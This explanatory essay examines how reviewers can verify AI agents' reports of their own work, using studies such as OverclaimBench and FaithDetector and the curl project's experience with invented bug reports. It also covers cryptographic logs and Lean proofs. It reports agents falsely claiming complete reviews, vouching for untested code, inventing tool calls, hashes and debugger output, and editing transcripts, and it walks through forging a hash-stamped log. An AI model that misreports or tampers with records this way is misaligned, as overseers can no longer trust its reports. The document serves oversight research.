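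Running the code exposes many invented functions, because the program stops with an error. But Python looks for a function only when it reaches the line that calls it. If the pump's script calls a nonexistent function only after a sensor failure, twenty normal runs will finish without an error. An engineer can find the fault earlier by checking every call against the library's documentation, or by using a program that does this without running the code. None of these checks will catch a real function that computes the wrong thing, such as one that returns the average stopping time when the script should report the longest.

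## Reports of tests and reviews that were never carried out

The pump report lists 20 runs with stopping times from 1.62 to 1.91 seconds, but a reviewer can't tell from the report whether anyone ran them. If a software agent did the work, the reviewer can check its trace, the saved record of its tool calls and their outputs.

### Overclaims

An overclaim is a statement in an agent's report about its own work that the agent's trace contradicts. Suppose the pump manufacturer asks an agent to review the 40 files of the pump's software. The agent overclaims if it writes "I reviewed all 40 files" when its trace contains text from only 31 of them.

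A reviewer can establish this just by comparing the report with the trace. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the agent lost count, guessed or learned in training that complete reviews get better ratings, or whether the nine unread files contain faults. An agent that reads 31 files, misses a serious fault in one of them and reports exactly which files it read has done a poor review without overclaiming.

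The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes "the software is safe" because that statement describes the pump rather than the agent's work. It also excludes a report that never mentions the nine unread files, although the omission may mislead the reader just as badly.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured both problems with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. They hid defects in each task's files.

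| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4, including a batch function that checks authorization only for the first account |
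| Review of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Eight of the models were proprietary and ran in their own companies' command-line programs. Each agent was asked to explain how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the prompts pressured it to lie. The files for each task fit within each proprietary model's context window, so a lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files.

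A program used the trace to determine which files an agent had touched. It first listed every line that occurs in only one file, then counted a file as touched if any of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output. A file therefore counted if a search result showed one such line, but not if only its filename appeared.

Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Smyth and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the reports from these runs into three groups, using the list of untouched files.

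| What the report did | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

A report counts as misleading here if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. By this measure, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, which is 55% of all runs. Only the 409 false claims are overclaims in the strict sense, and this distinction affects how models compare. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage in some way, but made a false claim about it in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. The classification seems reliable, since the judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the reports.

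In one run of the release task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules and added "not a sample". It had touched 175, and one of the other 46 contained the defect it missed. GPT-5.6-terra worded its claim more carefully on the same task, writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules.

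Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The ratio, about 1.8, is approximate because the comparison pools different tasks and models. The difference clearly comes mainly from unread files, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Users who are given a false claim of completeness don't know about the unread files. Agents that told users their review was incomplete missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

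The 32.4% is also a warning about honest reports. An agent can state its coverage accurately and still miss a third of the defects.

### Reviewing proofs

In the most extreme example, from the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs, wrote that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the three errors. In another run, Claude Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line and found two errors. It described the largest group of unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so a mathematician could use its report to decide what to read next.

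A model can open the right file and still approve a faulty proof. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof that contained an error and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly by adding a condition that the standard argument needs but the file lacked, and it didn't mention the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the text, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

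A record of opened files would not reveal this kind of failure, because it would show that the agent had read the proof. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's account of each step with the step itself.

### Dividing the work among several agents

One possible remedy for skipped files is to split the files among subagents, which each read a portion and report their findings to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600.

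| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. This fairly describes the incomplete reviews. But a user who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, so the share of all reports that mislead is more relevant to them. Delegation lowered that share from 46% to about 31%, even though almost none of the remaining gaps came with a warning.

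All these rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real developer sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary programming work, using a public collection of conversations between developers and agents. They looked for claims that the agent's records contradict or do not support. This category is broader than overclaims because it includes statements that go beyond the evidence without conflicting with it.

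They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reduced a checking program's output to a line showing that the program had run, and reported "All clean" |
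| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version |

In most of these examples, the agent had edited files, run tests and received good results, but had then drawn a conclusion that the results did not support. Clearing up a case took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time.

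Cases in which the agent admitted an error are convenient for research because the user and the agent agree that something was wrong. But they exclude errors that no user noticed, errors that a user fixed without comment, and claims that the agent went on defending. They probably also distort how common each type of error appears, because a user soon discovers that a feature doesn't work but may never find out that the explanation for a successful repair was wrong.

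To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. One author compared each report with the agent's records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share may be higher because the surviving records were not enough to settle some claims. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and company projects may differ.

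### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find these claims automatically. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra, which receives the report and a record of everything the agent did beforehand, but none of the user's later complaints. The program uses the four categories to pick out claims that can be checked, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the supporting excerpt. For the baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model access to the same records and asked it in one sentence to find such claims.

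They scored both methods by macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged claims that are really bad, with recall R, the share of bad claims that the method flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for bad claims and for good claims.

FaithDetector had a true-positive rate of 87.0% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%, compared with 59.7% and 4.2% for the baseline. The published rates imply that about 483 of the 2,356 claims tested were bad. FaithDetector caught about 420 of these and raised about 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught about 288 and raised about 78.

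If only 1% of claims were bad, instead of about 20%, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms at the same error rates. The result may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the same team defined the categories, labeled the claims and built the detector. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors.

A strict check can raise false alarms. FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the folder afterward. The human annotators accepted the claim. The records showed that the file had been absent before the command ran and that the command had succeeded, and this command normally creates the file.

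### When the test ran but shows something else

Even when a trace shows that a test ran, it may not support what the report says about the test, often because the agent changed the file afterward. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the records. Nine reports claimed achievements that the records contradicted, and in four of these the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

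All nine reports that contradicted the records were among the 40 that asserted completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial failure contradicted the records, although 21 is too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

A test run on the right version can still be too narrow. The builders in AgentSWE could try their work on a few example cases before Wang and colleagues tested it on new ones. Qwen3.6 built a database tool that recognized phrases from its two example requests and answered them with queries written in advance. The tool finished with 96 out of 100 points on the examples and failed all six new cases. On tasks that required a complete new agent, 11 runs finished with at least 90 points on the examples but averaged 9.9 on new cases. A report that gave the example score would be accurate, and Wang and colleagues did not count such reports as false, but a customer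 who took the score as evidence that the product works would be wrong.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a subtler case from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often collect output in memory, and the flush() command is supposed to send it on at once. In one Django component, flush() had no effect on the underlying output stream. A model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to fix this by changing the write() command instead, so that every write also flushed the stream. The project's test wrote some text, called flush(), wrote more text and then checked whether anything had flushed the stream. The writes had done so, and the test passed even though flush() still did nothing. The change also caused a crash with outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

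The test did check something, since it had failed on the original code, but it recorded only that a flush had occurred, not which command had caused it. The pump test could go wrong in the same way. If the test rig cuts the power at the end of each run, the log may show the motor stopping within 2 seconds even though the pump's software never sent a stop command.

In another of Gao's cases, a model's edit broke a function that the testing program needed. The program failed during startup, before running either of the two requested sets of tests, but the model reported the bug as fixed. Gao also examined a helper script that could end with the message "all tests clean" on a computer that lacked the program needed to run the tests. Gao chose the tasks because they showed how a passing result can mislead, so they don't measure how often this happens.

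### Invented evidence of execution

An agent can also make up the evidence itself. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after this change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This training may not have carried over to the file reviews because they were long but not impossible.

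Invented evidence burdens the people who receive it, as the experience of the open-source project curl shows. Curl's software transfers data over networks and has billions of installations. From April 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Crash reports normally include output from a debugger, a tool that shows the state of a program at the moment it failed. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), project leader Daniel Stenberg dissects one machine-written report. The function named as the cause did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and its processor values were made up.

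Debugger output is persuasive because it is detailed and used to take real work to produce. The curl team could not dismiss reports that included it at a glance. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members.

The project first tried to discourage the senders. LWN reported that a form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. By January 2026 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). That month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours,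 and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project ended the bounty on January 31, saying in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that the payments gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems.

In an October post, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg writes that the invented reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Ending the bounty may have helped, but large numbers of reports soon returned without any payment, and this time most were accurate, so better models probably explain much of the decline in invented reports.

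Many of the new reports include a reproducer, a short program or input that triggers the fault. Anyone can run it and see whether the program crashes, so readers no longer have to trust the pasted crash output. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes how a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5, each with a reproducer. However, a reproducer doesn't show that a fault is a security risk, and Stenberg finds that models are still poor at judging whether it is.

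Accurate reports also take time to assess. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July to recover. Since October 26, it has asked people to file less serious problems publicly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the volume of reports.

### Tying each claim to a record

Yang and colleagues propose that every important claim in a work report should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. Suppose an agent writes a script to analyze the pump's test log and reports that "the script passes all its tests". A version tied to the records could look like this:

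| Part of the claim | Entry | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Run all tests in the folder "pump_tests" | A test that the agent never ran |
| Output | 14 passed, 0 failed, with a link to the full output | A conclusion that the output does not support |
| File version | Hash of the script that the agent tested | A change made after the test |
| Not checked | Logs with missing sensor readings | A claim that is broader than the test |

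A program can check the first three entries by finding the command in the trace, comparing the quoted output with the recorded output, and comparing the reported hash with the delivered file's hash. Comparing the hashes would have exposed the mismatch in GPT-5.6 Sol's report. The list of what remains unchecked is harder to check, because an agent that overlooks a gap will also leave it off the list. Where possible, a program should compute this list from the trace, as OverclaimBench does for unread files.

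These entries would not expose the Django repair, because the command, the output and the file version were all genuine. Someone still has to check whether the test result came from the behavior described in the report. Models often make mistakes at this step too. When Gao had two models interpret test records, some of which were incomplete, all 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 27 of the answers misstated a fact or claimed more than the records supported.

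No study seems to have measured all the drawbacks of reporting this way, and Yang and colleagues note that its effect on readers' decisions is untested. One drawback is that tests have to be repeated, because any change to a file makes the earlier test evidence out of date. Rerunning a set of software tests may take minutes, while repeating 20 runs on a physical pump could take a day in the laboratory.

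Reports also take time to read. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labor. Attaching longer evidence to every claim could make review take even longer unless a program does most of the checking.

Strict checking can also make reports less informative. If developers penalize agents only for false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out work it did. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest an evaluation that compares three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should earn the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. Yang and colleagues also warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade the detector.

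These checks work only if the agent cannot alter the trace. The evaluation group METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (cited in Smyth et al.).

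## Checksums, digital signatures and audit trails

Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) reports that the agents in the hacking incident METR investigated also tried to edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Engineers can protect records with cryptography, but each method proves only a narrow claim, and a language model can write text that looks like the output of any of them.

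### What each method proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, digest or checksum. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters from 0–9 and a–f.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. Computing or checking the hash requires that key, so anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this problem because the signer signs with a private key and publishes a separate public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

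A hash chain protects the order of entries in a log. The hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. A change to entry 7 changes h₇ and therefore every later hash.

To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both. The service doesn't need to see the file itself.

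| Method | What a successful check proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed | Who hashed it, and when |
| Keyed hash | Somebody with the secret key processed this exact file | Which of the key's holders did so |
| Digital signature | Somebody used the private key to sign this exact file | Whether the owner read the file, or a thief used the key |
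| Hash chain | The entries and their order match the final hash | Whether somebody rebuilt the whole chain |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed no later than the stated time | Who made it, and how much earlier |

These guarantees also depend on the hash function. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older function MD5 as broken and SHA-1 as deprecated, because attackers can create two different files with the same hash. With MD5, a dishonest manufacturer could prepare a passing log and a failing log that share a hash, and later swap one for the other. No practical attack on SHA-256 is known.

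### An invented hash

Suppose a language model writing a pump report invents a SHA-256 hash for the log file instead of computing it. The 64 characters look convincing because real hashes also look random. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance that the invented one matches the file is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A reviewer who has the file can recompute the hash with one command and see that the reported one is wrong.

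To check a log file against its hash, the reviewer needs the file and the full hash. If the report gave only eight characters, such as "9f2c…e41b", a randomly invented hash would match about once in four billion attempts. But a forger could add spaces to a false log in billions of different ways until one version matched those eight characters, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

A mismatch can occur even when the hash is genuine. Saving a log on another operating system can change the invisible line-ending characters, which changes the hash but not the readings. Brömme therefore recommends setting rules for details such as character encoding and field order before computing a hash. A reviewer who finds a mismatch should first ask for the original file.

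Language models can sometimes work out a hash step by step, but not reliably. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5 hashes of short texts. Tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly through 196 tool calls. At 99% accuracy per step, about 14% of attempts would succeed. In 105 runs through one provider, the model gave 21 correct hashes, 13 wrong ones and no hash in the other 71, some of which were abandoned development runs. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary hash program gets the answer right in milliseconds, so an agent has no good reason not to use one.

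A model may also reproduce a hash it memorized in training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, class a request for the MD5 hash of "hello" as an easy question because models may have memorized the answer. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that BLOOM-176B had measurably memorized hashes that recurred in its training data. A model could therefore attach a genuine hash to the wrong file, and recomputing the file's hash would expose this error too.

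No published study seems to measure how often models invent hashes, commit identifiers or log entries, but isolated cases have been reported. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an agent reported the "correct SHA-256 output: a390fd2a" when the actual output was ac73dc29 (both values are apparently shortened). *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) shows a model presenting a real commit identifier, which labels a saved version of some code, as the hash of a malicious file.

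Two studies of similar fabrications give some idea of the problem, though neither gives a rate for invented hashes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) asked five models to find internet addresses hidden in scrambled code. They invented addresses in 0% to 4.8% of queries, depending on the model. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored answers for claims that a program had run and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and experts confirmed that ten of them described runs that never happened. Ten is a minimum because the search looked only for certain wordings.

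### A correct hash of an invented log

Suppose the model makes up 20 stopping times between 1.62 and 1.91 seconds, saves them in a file and runs a real hash program on it. The hash will match every time a reviewer recomputes it, because the file hasn't changed since the model invented its contents.

More cryptography wouldn't reveal that the log was invented. A valid signature would only show that somebody signed it with the company's key, and a timestamp would only show that it existed by a certain date.

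*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that made up the content of a missing file when their download tool failed, then saved the file and reported success. The fabricated file would still have a valid hash.

Hashes, signatures and timestamps can establish that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record describes what happened. The correct hash of an invented log is therefore a hollow artifact. *MemStrata* (2026), which presents a memory system for language models, acknowledges that its hashes and signatures reveal changes to the published files but can't stop a dishonest person from making up a test run or reporting only favorable runs.

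A matching hash can be stronger evidence when someone else repeats the work. A computation that gives exactly the same output every time also gives the same hash. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports on an AI agent that edits the internal numbers of language models directly. A second machine rebuilt all 45 finished models from the saved edits, and every hash matched the original, which is good evidence that those edits produce those models. An engineer could likewise rerun the pump's analysis script on the raw sensor data and compare the results. The physical test varies slightly from run to run, so if a second set of 20 runs gave exactly the same readings as the first, the reviewer should suspect copying.

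### Who can rewrite a log

The integrity of a log is doubtful if its author can change both the entries and their hashes. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents a tool that manages the instruction files for programming agents and logs every change to them. Each line of the log includes the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash of its own content, and a program checks the log by recomputing the hash of every line.

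The tool also lists the installed files in a lockfile and adds a keyed hash to it. By default, it derives the key from the lockfile's location on the computer.

Suppose the pump manufacturer protected its records this way, and run 7 took 2.31 seconds, which is over the limit. An author with write access could hide the failure as follows.

1. Change 2.31 to 1.81 in the line for run 7.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the new line and keep the first 16 characters.
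3. Replace the old hash with the new one. The checking program now finds nothing wrong.
4. If the lockfile also needs to change, edit it, obtain the key from the same computer and compute a new stamp.

Deleting run 7 would be even easier. Every remaining line would still match its own hash, so the author wouldn't need to recompute anything.

Madatha calls the log "hash-chained", but neither the description of its lines nor the published checking procedure includes a link from one line to the next. Madatha acknowledges that the lockfile's default stamp catches accidental damage, but that any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge a stamp. An organization could use its own signing key instead, although the tool doesn't support this yet.

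In testing, the tool caught all ten files that Madatha had altered. Madatha didn't change the recorded hashes, so the test didn't cover an author who alters a file and updates its hash to match. Madatha says the result shows only that "a hash check detects a changed hash".

A real hash chain would expose an author who simply deleted run 7, because the hash for run 8 depends on it. But an author who can write to the whole file can also recompute the later hashes, which takes less than a millisecond for 20 runs. The chain becomes useful when someone outside the author's control has a copy of a later hash. If the regulator received the final hash on the day of the test, any later rewriting would produce a hash that doesn't match the regulator's copy.

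### Receipts from the tool

The program that carries out a model's tool calls, called the runtime, can keep its own record of what happened.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, the time and a keyed hash. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt. If the pump report cites a test with no receipt, the model made up the call. If the receipt records 12 runs and the report lists 20, the report is wrong.

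Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of the made-up tool calls and 87.6% of the wrong counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, even though the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Basu notes that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

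The reader has to trust whoever operates the runtime and holds the key. A regulator would need that key to check the receipts, and could then also forge them. Digital signatures would be better for records that leave the company.

The keyed hash formula in the published receipt format also leaves out the number of results, although the paper says the hash protects that number. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change 12 runs to 20 without invalidating the keyed hash. The formula does include the hash of the tool's output, so a reviewer could still count the runs in the original output if somebody kept it.

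A valid receipt also doesn't make the tool's output correct. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims that the system labeled "Fully Verified" were true. Most of the others were false because the tool had returned wrong data.

### Records signed by each participant

When several agents, machines and people work together, each can sign its own messages. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record of these signed messages for groups of robots and AI models, so that investigators can work out who caused an accident. Each message names the earlier messages that led to it. Manufacturers, operators, insurers and regulators all hold a hash of the record, so none of them can rewrite it unnoticed.

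A forged message fails the signature check, and a deleted one leaves a gap. The system treats the gap as uncertainty, so nobody can prove their innocence by deleting evidence. In tests on simulated incidents based on real robot accidents, forged entries didn't change its findings about who was responsible.

These guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that the participants influence one another only through recorded messages. Even then, a participant can sign a false statement with a valid key, and the statement will pass every check. The record shows who signed it, which helps to establish responsibility.

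### Outside anchors

An anchor is a copy of a log's hash in a place that the log's owner can't change. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that chains an agent's actions together and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash stands for the batch. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it lets a reviewer check one entry with about seven other hashes instead of the whole batch. The recorder then links the batches:

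Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁),

where Mₜ is the hash of batch t. It publishes only Rₜ, which reveals nothing about the contents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events and measured how often each version of the recorder detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With outside anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
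| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. The edits in this test evidently did not change the other stored hashes, since a fully rebuilt chain would have looked consistent. The last row is therefore the best guide to what a determined author could do, and only the anchors detected that tampering.

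The choice of anchor determines whom the reader must trust.

| Anchor | Whom or what the reader must trust |
|---|---|
| None | The log's owner |
| Signed hash | The holder of the signing key |
| Public transparency log, which records hashes for anyone to inspect | The operator of that log |
| Timestamp authority | The authority |
| Public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain | The continued operation of the network |

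Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only one of these options that works when the parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. They tested only the blockchain and compared the other options without testing them. A pump manufacturer and its regulator could agree on a timestamp authority, so a blockchain would probably add little. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the simpler options may be better in such cases.

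Anchors don't protect events that the recorder hasn't yet published. With one event per second and 100 events per batch, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events without contradicting any anchor.

Timestamping a plan before the work begins can also protect it from undisclosed changes. *Don't Train It, Write It* fixed its test questions, hypotheses and decision rules in advance and timestamped their hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain before collecting the final results. The timestamps prove that the rules existed by a certain date, but readers still have to trust that nobody had seen the results by then. The pump manufacturer could timestamp the 2-second limit and the plan for 20 runs, which would prevent it from quietly relaxing the limit after a bad result.

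### Missing events and false entries

These methods protect only recorded data. Suppose the manufacturer runs the pump 30 times but switches on the recorder for only 20 runs, or deletes the ten slowest results before they reach the recorder. The 20 remaining entries will still have valid hashes, signatures and timestamps. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the missing runs, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their guarantees for this reason.

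To find missing runs, a reviewer needs an independent record of how many took place. In the pump test, this could be a counter inside the pump that the technician can't reset. A timestamped plan for 20 runs is weaker evidence, since the manufacturer could carry out the plan twice and submit the better set.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could certify that an unmodified recording program handles every tool call. This would make the program harder to bypass, but they haven't built it. The reader would also have to trust the hardware and its keys, and a technician could still run the pump by hand without the program recording it.

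False content can also enter before the first hash is computed. Brömme warns that a compromised logging program could discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Even an uncompromised program can record something false. If an agent uses a tool called "save_result" to save a made-up stopping time of 1.62 seconds, the runtime will issue a genuine receipt, but the receipt proves only that the tool received that number.

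The manufacturer can make this harder by having the test rig sign each reading before any model or technician handles it. A model could then no longer pass off an invented number as a measurement. But the rig would also sign a reading from a badly calibrated sensor or a different pump. To rule that out, someone has to inspect the rig and watch some of the runs.

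## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Hashes, signatures and receipts can't show whether the contents of a test log are true, but anyone who has the file containing a formal proof can recheck its reasoning. The pump report includes such a proof for the claim that the software sends a motor-off command within 2,000 milliseconds of a high flow reading.

### Proofs in prose

A proof in ordinary language can skip a step without looking incomplete. For example, a fluent attempt to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0, might correctly show that the expression is always odd and that it is prime for every n from 0 to 39, then add that "the other cases are similar". The claim is false because for n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

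Language models sometimes write a purported proof when the statement they are given is false. The benchmark BrokenMath (Petrov et al., 2025) gives models corrupted theorems and counts how often they "prove" them instead of objecting. According to Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the strongest model tested did so about 29% of the time. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the current rate may be quite different. Asking another model to grade the proof doesn't reliably catch the error. Koren also cites QEDBench (2026), in which some model judges gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations.

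Koren's study compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in economic theory, how to design incentives that deter manipulation of university grades. In the first, the model wrote a complete proof in a single pass, under rules that banned phrases such as "clearly" and "the other case is similar". In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's results while simulations tested them numerically. These checks exposed three false claims, including one that the payments would balance. In the third, several agents divided up the work, and a reviewer had to approve each result. The reviewer rejected one part of the project entirely.

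The single-pass proof looked the most finished, although no second model or simulation had checked it. The multi-agent output looked the least finished because it flagged many unproved steps. This comparison covers only one problem and one pair of models, and Koren doesn't show that the polished proof was wrong. The single-pass output also flagged some of its own limitations. But a model can't flag an error it doesn't detect, and strict writing rules make a faulty proof look as careful as a sound one.

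### What the kernel does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's formal language.
2. The author writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. A person or a language model can do this.
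3. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, a single expression that contains every logical step.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the term proves the statement.

Only the last step, the kernel's check, has to be trustworthy. If a buggy tactic or a model's guess produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the system's creator, gives a simple example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. Lean rejects k = 2 because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

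The proof about primes would fail too. The kernel would accept the 40 calculations, but Lean has no command that means "the other cases are similar". The author would have to prove the case n = 40, which is impossible.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. A long Lean file is therefore no longer a sign of human labor, but Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, applies the same rules no matter who wrote it.

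### Files that look proved

A Lean file can build successfully even if a proof in it is incomplete, so Lean's reference manual recommends the command `#print axioms`. The command lists every axiom, or statement accepted without proof, that a theorem depends on, including those used in supporting theorems.

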